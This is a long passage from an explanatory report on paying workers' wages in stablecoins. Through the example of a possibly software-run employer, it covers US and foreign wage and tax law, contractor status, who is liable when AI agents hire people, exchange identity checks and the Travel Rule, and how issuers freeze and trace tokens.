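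A few states have started to loosen their rules, though not specifically for stablecoins. Missouri now lets employers pay in physical or electronic specie, meaning gold and silver, when an employee asks for it, according to St. James and Stilley's *No Joke*. Michigan Votes' *2026 House Bill 5670* (2026) describes a bill that would give salaried state civil servants the option of being paid in cryptocurrency. An Oklahoma bill would let workers and employers negotiate pay in bitcoin, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Oklahoma Introduces Bill Allowing State Employees and Vendors to Be Paid* (2026). All three depend on the worker wanting the alternative, so none would let Shelfworks impose tokens on a fitter who asked for dollars.

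The GENIUS Act, the July 2025 federal law on stablecoins, regulates issuers and doesn't settle what counts as wages. The Labor Department doesn't appear to have published any guidance on stablecoin wages since then. It could answer the question in an opinion letter; it relaunched its opinion letter program and issued six letters on wage and leave law in January 2026, according to Mondaq. Until the department answers, a cautious employer would pay at least the minimum wage and overtime in dollars.

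### The tax office wants dollars

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats stablecoins as property. Its *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions* state that wages in any form are subject to the usual employment taxes, based on the tokens' dollar value when the worker receives them. The employer must withhold income tax and the worker's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, and report the wages on Form W-2.

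Because stablecoins are property, each payment is also a sale for tax purposes. If Shelfworks bought 1,500 USDC for $1,499 and paid it to Luis when it was worth $1,500, Shelfworks has a capital gain of $1. If Luis later sells it for $1,498, he has $1,500 of wages and a capital loss of $2. The amounts are trivial, but paying 1,000 workers monthly produces 12,000 such sales a year for the employer alone. Software can track these easily, but an accountant quoted by Thomson Reuters warns that employers who pay in stablecoins create, at a minimum, a reporting burden for their workers. Mondaq reports that a Treasury official has said the department is unlikely to treat stablecoins as cash, so relief doesn't look close.

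Shelfworks then has to pay the taxes, and the IRS doesn't accept cryptocurrency for employment tax deposits. Social Security and Medicare take 7.65% of wages from the worker and another 7.65% from the employer. On a monthly payroll of $1.5 million, that comes to $229,500 before any income tax. Employers must deposit these taxes electronically, which normally means using a bank account or a payroll firm that has one. An employer that holds only USDC would therefore have to sell at least that much of it for dollars every month and get the dollars into the banking system.

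To file payroll taxes, an employer also needs an identification number, and the application must name a "responsible party" who controls the organization or its funds. This must be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. The form doesn't require a copy of an identity document, so it is weaker evidence of identity than a bank's check, but a memberless LLC run by software could not truthfully complete it.

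That individual can owe the full amount of any withheld taxes personally if they are responsible for paying them over and wilfully fail to do so, even if the employer is a company. For Shelfworks, the workers' share of Social Security and Medicare alone is $114,750 a month. A treasurer who signed whatever the software produced would be taking a serious risk, at least once they knew the taxes were overdue.

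### Germany and Dubai

Courts in Germany and Dubai have enforced promises to pay people in cryptocurrency, with different safeguards.

In Germany, a company that dealt in cryptocurrencies paid an employee a basic salary of €2,400 a month before tax, according to Härting. Her contract also promised her a commission, calculated in euros and paid in ether. When she sued for the ether, the company argued that the promise was unlawful because German law requires employers to pay wages in euros, according to FGvW. The Federal Labour Court ruled on 16 April 2025 that ether isn't money, but that an employer can provide it as a benefit in kind if this is objectively in the employee's interest. The part of her pay that creditors could not seize still had to be in money, according to Heuking's *Cryptocurrency as part of renumeration* (2025). The court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't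 established enough facts to calculate that part.

Like the FLSA rule, this guarantees a basic amount in ordinary money and leaves more freedom above it. The German threshold is stricter for a low-paid worker. In April 2025, creditors could take nothing from someone without dependants who earned less than about €1,500 a month after tax, so a fitter on that wage would have to receive all of it in euros.

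The Dubai case concerned a salary paid partly in dirhams and partly in EcoWatt, a cryptocurrency. In 2024 the Dubai Court of First Instance ordered the employer to pay the 5,250-token part of the salary for six months in tokens, without requiring conversion into dirhams, according to Lexis' *Dubai* (2024). Pinsent Masons' *Cryptocurrencies can be used to pay salaries in Dubai* explains that the court had refused to enforce a token-pay clause in an earlier case because there was no clear way to value the tokens. A stablecoin would mostly avoid that objection.

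The ruling is limited evidence that an employer in Dubai can run its whole payroll on tokens, because it came from a first-instance court and the salary was partly in dirhams. Employers in the United Arab Emirates must register salary payments with the country's wage protection system, which, according to Lexis, works only in dirhams. The government has since announced plans to let residents receive salaries in digital currencies, according to *Crypto provisions in employment contracts may be enforceable* (Maqbool, 2025).

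In both cases the worker was the one who wanted the cryptocurrency. Rules about the form of wages exist to protect workers, but the German employer tried to use such a rule to avoid paying what it had promised.

### Why contractors are easier to pay

The stablecoin recipients Deel counted were contractors, as are the teams ENS DAO pays. Wage law is probably a large part of the reason. The FLSA's minimum wage, overtime and record-keeping rules apply only to employees, according to the eCFR, so a business and a contractor can agree on payment entirely in USDC.

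The table compares Luis's position in each role, on pay of $18,000 a year.

| Duty under federal law | Luis is an employee | Luis is a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and overtime | Yes, in dollars | No |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | $1,377 from Shelfworks and $1,377 from Luis | About $2,543 from Luis |
| Income tax | Shelfworks withholds it | Luis normally pays it himself |
| Annual report of his pay | Form W-2 | Form 1099-NEC, if he receives at least $2,000 |

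If Shelfworks hired 1,000 contractors instead of employees, it would save almost $1.4 million a year in payroll taxes and would usually have no wage taxes to deposit. It would still need an identification number for the annual forms and a taxpayer number from each contractor. If Luis refused to give his number, Shelfworks would generally have to withhold 24% of his pay and send it to the IRS in dollars. These US duties mostly do not apply to a foreign contractor who works abroad, although the contractor's own country may have others.

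### When a court would disagree

Under the FLSA, Luis is a contractor if he is in business for himself and an employee if he depends economically on Shelfworks for work, regardless of what he is called. On 19 November 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for deciding which he is, which takes effect on 22 January 2027. The two main factors are how much control Luis has over the work and whether he can make a profit or loss through his own initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and how far the work is part of a larger production process can also count. What happens in practice matters more than what the contract allows.

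An earlier Labor Department letter about an online marketplace illustrates what a real contractor looks like. According to TechServe Alliance, the service providers chose when, where and how they worked. They used their own tools, could hire helpers, often worked through competing platforms and could negotiate their rates. If Shelfworks offers jobs on these terms, its fitters are probably contractors under federal law. If its software sets a fixed price, assigns each day's jobs and drops anyone who declines two in a row, the fitters look much more like employees. Whether a human or a program gives the instructions shouldn't make much difference, because the test is how dependent the worker is.

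JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary on a site where AI agents hire people, argues that the case for treating a worker as an employee gets stronger as an algorithm specifies the task more exactly. This is partly right, since an exact script for every hour of Luis's day would be good evidence of control. But a customer who gives a plumber precise measurements for a pipe doesn't become the plumber's employer, and a request to photograph one shop sign may be very specific and take five minutes. Software that hires a different person for each small task could therefore give detailed instructions and still have few employees.

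California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have stricter tests for contractor status than the federal one, according to Gregston (2026), in *DOL proposes independent contractor rule to replace Biden-era standard*, and the new federal rule doesn't override them. In California a business generally has to show, among other things, that the worker does something outside its usual line of business. Shelfworks sells shelf-fitting and Luis fits shelves, so he would very likely be an employee under that test even if he chose his own hours. The new rule also doesn't change the separate test the IRS applies for tax purposes.

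Courts abroad also disagree about the status of similar workers. JURIST notes that the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers a right to the minimum wage in 2021, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. An employer with fitters in 20 countries could easily get their status wrong in some of those countries.

### Who owes the wages when software hires

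Suppose an AI agent offers Luis a job, and he does it but isn't paid. The JURIST commentary claims that no contract or labor law covers this arrangement because "no legal system recognizes the hiring party as a person".

The claim is right about the AI agent. Luis can't sue a program, and some states expressly rule out AI personhood. But the program that does the hiring doesn't have to be the employer. If a company's recruiter offers Luis a job, his contract is with the company. Similarly, under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by software acting as an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. According to the commentary, the AI agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer, and both are persons in law.

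The commentary also relies on Dan-Cohen, but his ownerless corporation counts against the commentary's claim, because handing the company over to computers barely changes its legal status. If Dan-Cohen and Bayern are right, the hiring party could be a recognized legal person with no humans in it. Luis would then know whom to sue, though he might still not get paid.

Luis can first seek his wages from the legal wrapper, Shelfworks, which owes them if the agent hired him on its behalf. Its members normally aren't liable, but wage law makes some exceptions. New York makes the ten members with the largest ownership stakes in an LLC formed there personally liable for its employees' unpaid wages. The FLSA's definition of an employer also includes people who act in the employer's interest towards its employees, and courts have used it to hold managers and owners personally liable. In 2013 a federal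 appeals court held that the owner and chief executive of Gristede's, a New York supermarket chain, was an employer under the act because of his control over the company, although he didn't supervise the workers directly.

Dana could be in a similar position if she set the fitters' rates and could stop the payroll. It is less clear whether an upgrade key she had never used would be enough. If 1,000 employees each worked 160 unpaid hours, they could claim $1.16 million in federal minimum wages and usually an equal amount in damages.

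Without a wrapper, the obvious party to the contract is the deployer, whoever set the agent to work. If Dana connects an agent to her own account and tells it to get a shelf fitted, she is the customer, and she would struggle to argue that the agent made the contract for itself. The case is harder if the agent exceeds its instructions, for example by hiring 50 fitters when she wanted one. A court might still bind her if she had let the agent appear to have that authority, as courts often do when a human agent exceeds instructions.

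A platform that only introduces the two sides probably owes only what it promises in its terms. If it sets the pay, controls the schedule or can dismiss workers, it is more likely to be a joint employer, which would make it liable for the wages along with the other employer. The US Department of Labor (2026) proposed a rule on joint employers in April. The platform may be the best defendant for Luis to sue, since it is likely to have a bank account, a known address and human managers.

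An unpaid worker has the fewest options when a memberless LLC hires him directly and pays from its own wallet, because no member, manager or platform shares the debt. An ordinary small business that fails can leave its staff unpaid too, but a labor inspector can usually find the owner and ask where the money went.

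## Cashing out wages: what exchanges check, and about whom

Suppose Shelfworks does pay Luis, and 1,500 USDC arrives in his self-custodial wallet at the end of the month. His landlord wants dollars, so Luis sells the tokens at an exchange. The exchange will learn a lot about Luis but probably very little about Shelfworks, because anti-money-laundering rules mostly require financial firms to identify their own customers, and Shelfworks isn't one.

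### One payday

Luis has to open an account before he can sell anything. He gives his name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and photographs his driving licence and usually his face. The exchange compares these with other records and with sanctions lists, and may ask what he does for a living. It then gives him a deposit address, and he sends the 1,500 USDC there.

Before crediting the deposit, the exchange looks up the address that sent it. Exchanges usually buy software for this from blockchain analytics firms. These firms label addresses they have connected to thefts, sanctioned people or known businesses, and score other addresses by their dealings with the labelled ones. If the score raises no concern, Luis can sell. With a 0.5% fee, the exchange would send $1,492.50 to his bank account. His bank would see a payment from the exchange, with no mention of Shelfworks.

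*Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (Financial Action Task Force, 2026) describes an example of this screening from Singapore. A licensed payment firm held two wallets that had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from the same outside wallet, which had received $200,000 from a wallet linked to terrorist financing. At most about 3% of the money that reached the firm could have come from the suspect wallet, but the software still detected the connection.

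A risk score is useful evidence of where money has been, but almost none of who runs the company that sent it. If Shelfworks's customers are ordinary households that pay in USDC, its address will probably get a good score whether Dana or software runs the company. FATF also notes that analytics firms' results are hard to compare because the firms use different categories, so two exchanges could treat the same deposit differently.

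| What the exchange may learn | About whom | Where it comes from | Does anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address, identity document | Luis | Luis | Yes, the exchange |
| Occupation | Luis | Luis, if the exchange asks | Not always |
| Sending address and its past transfers | Whoever holds the key | The blockchain | The transfers are certain, but the key holder's identity isn't |
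| Risk score | The sending address | An analytics firm | No, it is an estimate |
| Employer's name | Shelfworks | Luis, if the exchange asks | Sometimes, from his documents |
| Employer's owners and managers | Dana, if she is still involved | Normally nowhere | No |

With an ordinary bank payroll, the employer's bank identifies someone who controls the employer before Luis gets his first wages. Direct payment in stablecoins involves no such bank. If all 1,000 fitters cash out at exchanges, the exchanges will check each fitter's identity, but not that of any human who owns or controls Shelfworks.

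The result would be different if Shelfworks had its own account at an exchange. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) requires exchanges to identify the beneficial owners of their company customers, or the senior managers if they can't find any beneficial owners. A memberless LLC run by software has neither, and an exchange that can't complete its checks must turn the customer away. Most of the regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

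### When the exchange asks where the money came from

Under the 2027 EU rules, an exchange must identify its customers, compare their transactions with what it knows about them and, where necessary, look into the source of their funds. It must also examine the origin, destination and purpose of any transaction that is complex, unusually large, part of an unusual pattern or without an obvious economic or lawful purpose. A shelf fitter's steady income of $1,500 a month probably meets none of these conditions. The exchange might well question a customer who described himself as a student and then received $6,000 in a week.

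European Banking Authority guidelines that have applied since 30 December 2024 treat transfers from exchanges to self-custodial wallets as high risk. According to Ledger Insights' *EU Banking Authority crypto AML rules penalize self hosted wallets, DeFi*, these transfers generally lead to questions about a customer's income and wealth as well as their identity.

A payroll also looks a bit like money laundering. FATF's warning signs include sending a large value of stablecoins to many apparently unconnected people in a short time, as a batch payment to 1,000 fitters does, and converting recently deposited stablecoins into ordinary money, as a fitter does on payday to pay his rent. FATF has larger sums than $1,500 in mind, and these signs are only reasons to look more closely. An exchange with a few dozen fitters as customers could probably infer that similar amounts from one address on the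 same day each month are wages.

If the exchange does ask, Luis can send his contract and payslips, which may be where it first sees the name Shelfworks. A careful compliance officer might look the company up and find no one but a registered agent in Wyoming. But the officer mainly has to decide whether Luis's explanation is believable, and a contract that matches the payments is good evidence for it, even if software negotiated the terms. The exchange doesn't normally have to establish who controls his employer, although it may still decline the business.

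Luis bears the consequences if the exchange isn't satisfied. Under the 2027 rules, an exchange that can't complete its checks must refuse the transaction, end the relationship and consider reporting him to the authorities. He would have some protection against a faulty algorithm, because the regulation requires meaningful human intervention when an exchange uses an automated system to refuse or drop a customer. He could also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

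A bad score for Shelfworks's address would affect the whole workforce. If one large customer paid Shelfworks with stolen tokens, the exchange could question hundreds of fitters in the same week about money they had earned honestly. Most would know as little about Shelfworks's customers as the exchange does, so they would need Shelfworks to explain where the money came from, and it might have no human who could do that.

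### The Travel Rule

The Travel Rule requires financial firms to pass on the sender's and recipient's identities with a transfer. It could give Luis's exchange the name of his employer even if no one suspects him of anything. Whether it does depends on the country and on whose wallet the tokens come from.

In the United States, the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more between financial institutions, which for this purpose include exchanges. Luis's $1,500 is below the threshold. A larger payment from Shelfworks's own wallet wouldn't trigger the rule either, because there would be no sending institution to pass on information. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed requiring banks and exchanges to record the other party's name and address for transfers above $3,000 to or from self-custodial wallets, but it didn't adopt the proposal at the time.

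The European Union's Travel Rule regulation has no minimum amount. For every transfer, the sender's exchange must verify the sender's details and pass them on with the recipient's name. When tokens arrive from a self-custodial wallet, the recipient's exchange must obtain and keep the same information itself, which in practice usually means asking its own customer. It must verify the recipient's details but not the sender's. If the transfer exceeds €1,000, it must also take steps to assess whether its customer owns or controls the sending address.

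The table shows what information Luis's exchange would get about the sender if he lived in the United States or in Spain, where his $1,500 is worth more than €1,000.

| How the $1,500 reaches Luis's exchange | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Shelfworks sends it from an account at another exchange | Nothing, because it is under $3,000 | Shelfworks's name, which the other exchange has verified |
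| Shelfworks sends it from its own wallet to Luis's exchange account | Nothing | Shelfworks's name, probably supplied by Luis, which his exchange need not verify |
| Shelfworks pays Luis's own wallet, and Luis deposits the tokens | Nothing | Luis's name, because he is now the sender |

Luis's payday fits the last row. The Spanish exchange would ask who controls the sending address, and Luis could truthfully answer that he does. The earlier transfer from Shelfworks was between two self-custodial wallets, so no financial firm took part and the Travel Rule doesn't cover it. The exchange can still see that transfer on the blockchain, but only as a payment from an unnamed address.

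Even when the Travel Rule works as intended, the exchange gets the name of the company sending the money but not necessarily the names of the people who own or control it, because the regulation doesn't require them. The record is therefore a decent lead to a legal wrapper, but someone would still have to find out who, if anyone, is in charge of it.

### Europe's rules from July 2027

The European Parliament's draft of the 2027 regulation would have required exchanges to identify and verify whoever owned or controlled a self-custodial wallet on the other side of a transfer, even if that person wasn't a customer. It would also have barred some transfers of €1,000 or more involving these wallets. The European FinTech Association objected in its *Position paper on crypto assets under the Anti Money Laundering Regulation* that firms would have to store sensitive data about people they had no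 relationship with. The association wanted lawmakers to drop the limit or raise it to match the limit on cash, which it put at €7,000 or €10,000.

The privacy objection is strong when the sender is a private person, such as a cousin repaying a loan, but much weaker when the sender is a company with 1,000 employees, who should be able to find out who runs it anyway.

The final European Union regulation omits the €1,000 ban and makes identifying the other person one option among several. An exchange must assess the risk of transfers to and from self-custodial wallets and take at least one measure to reduce it. It can identify the sender or recipient, or that party's beneficial owner. It can also ask for more information about the tokens' origin or destination, monitor the transactions more closely, or manage the risk in some other way.

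An exchange that takes the option of identifying a sender's beneficial owner could look for a human behind Shelfworks. But for a $1,500 wage, most exchanges will probably choose closer monitoring, which costs little and doesn't depend on a stranger's cooperation. And when Luis deposits tokens from his own wallet, he is the sender, so an exchange that identified every sender would only identify him again.

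The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on these measures by 10 July 2027. If it told exchanges to examine the transfer that preceded the deposit, as well as the deposit itself, employers that pay directly would be easier to identify, but their workers would face many more questions.

Some of the other changes make little difference to Luis. From July 2027, exchanges must carry out full customer checks on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, counting linked transactions together, and must verify the customer's identity even below that amount. Luis gets the full check whatever the amount, because he has an account. The regulation also bans exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban doesn't cover self-custodial wallets, because no firm keeps an account for the person who holds the key.

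Luis now has fewer exchanges to choose from in Spain. Since 1 July 2026, an exchange has needed authorization under the EU's main cryptocurrency law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), to keep serving customers there, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA advisory note on money laundering risks as MiCA transitional period ends* (2026).

### What other countries do about self-custodial wallets

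FATF's standards apply to firms that handle cryptocurrency for other people, and generally not to the people themselves. Companies that only supply wallet software or devices don't have to identify anyone either. The standards therefore don't cover payments from Shelfworks's wallet to Luis's, although FATF considers such payments inherently riskier. FATF advises exchanges to collect the sender's and recipient's details even when one of them uses a self-custodial wallet.

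Some exchanges also limit how much a customer can send to a self-custodial wallet, while others verify who owns it. Some regulators deny licences to platforms that allow any such transfers. In Singapore, the measures regulators expect from exchanges include accepting transfers only to and from wallets the customer owns. An exchange that applied this strictly would reject a payment straight from Shelfworks to Luis's exchange account, so his wages would have to go through his own wallet first. This would make the exchange more certain about Luis without giving it any more information about his employer.

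Hong Kong's rules allow a control that could reach the payer. Stablecoin issuers there can start with an "allow-list", which lets only approved addresses use the token. If the issuer identified the holder of each address before approving it, Shelfworks couldn't hold the token until the issuer knew who it was. This would close most of the gap between checks on workers and checks on employers, but it would also remove much of what people like about stablecoins. The rules let issuers adopt a more open system later if they can manage the added risk.

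FATF (2026) reported in July that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions in its survey, or 83%, had passed a Travel Rule law, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 (60%) had taken no supervisory or enforcement action on it, though the report's summary gives the share as "almost half". Many of these laws are new, so some of the inaction is understandable. The survey probably also overstates how strict countries are overall, because FATF's network has about 200 members and those that didn't reply are unlikely to be stricter than those that did.

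If an employer has workers in 20 countries, the checks on them could vary a lot. A fitter in Spain might have to explain a deposit that an exchange elsewhere would accept without question.

### Pay that never reaches an exchange

Some wages never pass through an exchange. Workers can sell tokens to another person for local money, spend them with a card, or hand them to a shop or landlord that accepts them. There is no reliable measure of how much pay takes each route. FATF has tried to measure transfers that involve no regulated firm, but figures from different data companies disagreed so much that it couldn't give a definitive total. In FATF's July survey, only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect and assess data on these transfers, yet 58 of the 66 that rated the transfers' risk called it high. Even a reliable total wouldn't show how much was payroll, since it would mix wages with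 savings, trading and crime.

Selling stablecoins to another person works best for small amounts in places where many people want dollars. The seller must find a buyer with the right amount of local money, and either side may cheat. It can also cause trouble with the seller's bank, because launderers use peer-to-peer platforms too, and a series of payments from strangers may look suspicious.

Selling tokens to private buyers would be awkward for a large workforce. Shelfworks's fitters receive a total of $1.5 million a month. If the average buyer wanted $500 worth of tokens, the fitters would need to make 3,000 sales every month. A handful of dealers could buy everything, but FATF's standards treat anyone in the business of swapping tokens for money much like an exchange, with the same duty to identify customers. FATF finds unlicensed dealers in many laundering cases, and a workforce that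 relied on them could lose its access to cash whenever the police closed one.

Cards are more practical. When Luis pays in a shop, the card company sells enough of his tokens to cover the bill, and the shop receives ordinary money. But a bank or licensed payment firm normally issues the card and identifies the cardholder, so Luis still has his identity checked, by the card issuer rather than the exchange.

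Spending USDC directly moves the identity check to the recipient. If Luis's landlord accepted $900 of rent in USDC, Luis would need to sell only the other $600. But the landlord probably has a mortgage and property tax to pay in dollars, and would have to use an exchange to get them. Few American landlords or shops are likely to want this, because so few of their customers pay in cryptocurrency.

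The purchases that FATF can document are unusual. It cites an assessment that North Korean organizations have used USDT in sales of military equipment and of raw materials such as copper for munitions. These sales suggest that large deals can go ahead without anyone cashing out first, at least when the parties have strong reasons to avoid banks, but they are weak evidence that 1,000 fitters could buy their groceries with USDT.

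### Whether wages still depend on banks

Stablecoin wages on a large scale will probably continue to depend on banks. According to FATF, tokens backed by ordinary currencies made up 95% of the value of all stablecoins in October 2025. Since Luis normally can't redeem his tokens with the issuer, he relies on an exchange that has a bank account.

The trading figures also suggest that wages are a small part of stablecoin use. In October 2025 all stablecoins together were worth $316 billion, and $156 billion worth changed hands in 24 hours. People don't spend half their money every day, so most of this was presumably trading. FATF cites an analysis by the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors financial stability, which attributes the size of the market to trading in other cryptocurrencies and questions how much of it is payments.

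The opposing view, that workers increasingly have no reason to cash out, is most convincing in countries with weak currencies. The Nigerian naira lost more than half its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024. A contractor in Lagos who received $1,500 in June 2023, changed it into naira and kept it at home would have had less than $750 worth by the following February. In USDC, the $1,500 would have kept its dollar value. FATF reports that people in countries with unstable currencies use stablecoins as savings, though it doesn't say how many.

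Poor access to banking makes stablecoins both more attractive and harder to cash out. In the World Bank's 2021 survey, about 45% of adults in Nigeria and 51% in the Philippines had an account with a bank or a mobile money provider. Stablecoins give someone without an account a way to receive and store dollars, but an exchange has nowhere to send that person's local currency. They are more likely to need a private buyer, which limits how much they can sell and how safely.

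Both views can be right about the same worker. The contractor in Lagos might save $500 of her pay in tokens and sell $1,000 within a week, because she pays for rent, food and school fees in naira. Few people can afford to save most of their wages, so most workers probably sell more than they save. A workforce of thousands would then need licensed exchanges, card issuers or banks for most of its pay. This could change if shops and landlords began paying their own suppliers in tokens, which FATF has asked countries to watch for.

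An investigator trying to find the human behind an employer like Shelfworks can at least visit a worker who cashed out at an exchange and ask who hired him, because the exchange has his verified name and address. There may be no such record for a worker who keeps his wages in tokens and spends them directly.

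## How payments can be frozen and traced

Authorities can still reach wages that never pass through an exchange, because the token issuer can freeze them, even in a self-custodial wallet, and anyone can trace them on the public ledger. Neither requires knowing who runs the employer, so an issuer could freeze Shelfworks's payroll without anyone finding out whether a human controls the organization.

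### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin's smart contract records how many tokens each address holds. The contracts for USDC and USDT also contain a blacklist that only the issuer can change. When Shelfworks sends Luis $1,500, the contract checks this list before changing either balance and rejects the payment if Shelfworks's address is on it. The tokens remain visible at that address and Shelfworks still has its secret key, but the key can no longer move them.

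USDC's contract rejects payments to a blocked address as well as from it. USDT's contract only stops the address from sending, so customers could keep paying a blocked treasury without noticing anything wrong. Each block covers only one token. If Shelfworks also held ether, it could still spend the ether, which has no issuer (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*).

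Some issuers can also destroy, or "burn", tokens and issue the same number to another address, for example to repay a fraud victim. Tether does this often. It has burned more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* Circle's powers seem more limited. The US Justice Department is asking a court for frozen USDC worth $1.17 billion, but Circle can't move the original tokens and might have to create replacements, according to *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026). The originals would then have to stay frozen permanently, or two tokens would have a claim on the same dollar of reserves.

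An issuer can block an address within seconds of deciding to, but the decision usually takes longer. On 9 November 2026 Tether blocked five addresses holding 24.35 million USDT in a single Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). One of the fastest large responses followed a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October, which early reports put at $6.4 billion in 20 minutes. Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million the same day.

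By late November the authorities had frozen, seized or recovered more than $2.9 billion, according to *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026). That is less than half of the early estimate, so even a response within hours can be too slow when thieves move money within minutes. An employer's treasury is probably easier to freeze, because customers and workers know its address and it must hold a lot of money just before payday.

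### Who can ask for a freeze

Issuers mostly freeze funds in response to requests from police, courts and regulators, matches with sanctions lists, or signs that the money came from fraud, theft or terrorist financing, according to *Whitepaper (Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk)* (2026). They can also freeze funds without a request. In 2023 Tether announced that it would voluntarily freeze addresses newly added to the US sanctions list. Circle reserves the right in its terms to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses", as *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes.

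Courts outside the United States can order freezes too. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi told Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

*Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* (Woodman, 2026) reports that Circle has denied some police requests to freeze tokens. In Wisconsin, prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor for failing to comply with a warrant to recover a scam victim's money. Circle replied that it lacked the technical ability to comply and that the court had no jurisdiction over it. The technical defence is plausible, given that Circle apparently can't move the frozen Binance tokens either, but it doesn't explain why Circle refused to freeze tokens, which it clearly can do.

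An unpaid fitter would probably need a court order before any issuer blocked Shelfworks's treasury. If he got one, he would only need to know where the money was, not who controlled it. For a worker hired by a memberless LLC, this could be a better remedy than looking for an owner who doesn't exist, though a freeze alone wouldn't pay him.

Getting frozen money released is harder for an employer with no humans. Circle said after the Binance freeze that blocking tokens doesn't decide who owns them, so somebody has to claim them. In a US civil forfeiture case, a claimant must state its interest in the property under penalty of perjury, and a company needs a person to sign for it. Bayern's lawyer on retainer could file the papers, but someone would still have to swear to the facts. A concealed employer might have to produce a human or lose its treasury.

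Tether has removed only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses from its list, according to EMM Legal. That could mean that most of the freezes were justified, that criminals rarely ask for their money back, or that honest owners find it very hard to appeal. Daodu warns that an issuer can block honest owners who unknowingly received stolen tokens in a private trade. The same could happen to a fitter whose employer had a dishonest customer.

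### How much Tether and Circle have frozen

yyctrader reports in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement* that in April 2026 Tether put the total it had frozen worldwide at more than $4.4 billion, across more than 2,300 cases. Tether had just frozen $344 million at two addresses after US authorities shared information about them. Adding the $1.57 billion from October brings the total to about $6 billion, not counting anything Tether froze in between.

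*StableAML* (2026), a study that uses machine learning to detect laundering, cites a 2025 estimate that Circle had frozen more than $1 billion. The Binance case adds roughly $1.1 billion, which probably brings Circle's total above $2.1 billion now. Both sums are minimums for what the companies have ever frozen, including tokens the issuers later destroyed or released.

Tether blocked 4,858 addresses holding $2.24 billion in one recent 12-month period, according to EMM Legal. The average was about $461,000 per address, although a few very large cases must pull it up. Luis's $1,500 is far below that average, while the $1.5 million in Shelfworks's treasury the day before payday is more than three times as large. The authorities would have much more reason to ask for a freeze on the employer than on its workers.

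### What US law will require of issuers

The GENIUS Act and a final rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, both take effect on 18 January 2027. The rule covers reserves, redemption and risk management. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

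FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed a rule on those subjects in April 2026. Issuers would have 12 months to comply after the final version is published, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*. But the act itself already allows an issuer to offer payment stablecoins only if it can and will carry out any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its tokens.

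FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) describes a lawful order as one from a federal agency or court, so a warrant from a Wisconsin county might not count. But issuers would also need to be able to block transactions that violate state law, and a state prosecutor could rely on that requirement.

How far these duties reach depends on whether a transaction is in the primary or secondary market. In the primary market, an issuer deals directly with a user, for example when Circle redeems tokens for an exchange. In the secondary market, the issuer takes part only through its smart contract. A payment from Shelfworks's wallet to Luis's is secondary, as are most payments between people. The table combines the April proposal with the June 2026 proposal on customer identification.

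| Proposed duty of the issuer | A customer redeems tokens with the issuer | Shelfworks pays Luis from its own wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the people involved | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No |
| Be able to block illegal transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Obey lawful orders to freeze | Yes | Yes |
| Screen for sanctions violations | Yes | Yes |

*Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the regulators considered asking issuers to identify every holder, but provisionally rejected such a "global" check as unfeasible. This was reasonable, because many issuers deal directly with only a small number of large firms, mostly exchanges, which pass the tokens on to everyone else. An issuer such as Circle would have to identify huge numbers of holders it has no direct dealings with, and it would need something like Hong Kong's allow-list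 to enforce the check.

In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, says the plan raises new questions for stablecoins issued abroad. Those questions matter for payroll because Tether is based in El Salvador.

On 5 October FinCEN (2026) withdrew its 2020 record-keeping proposal for self-custodial wallets and a proposal on mixers, services that pool many users' cryptocurrency to obscure who paid whom. The United States is strengthening the power to freeze tokens while largely giving up on identifying the people who hold them. Circle would have to stop Shelfworks's payments if ordered to, but it wouldn't need to know about Shelfworks before then.

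### Following payments on the ledger

Every stablecoin transfer on a public blockchain shows the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. Someone who knows Luis's address can find his $1,500, see where it came from and look up every other payment that Shelfworks made. A batch payment makes this easier, because a single transaction lists the whole workforce. Luis could find out on payday that the fitters at other addresses earn $200 more than he does, which an ordinary payroll department would try to keep private.

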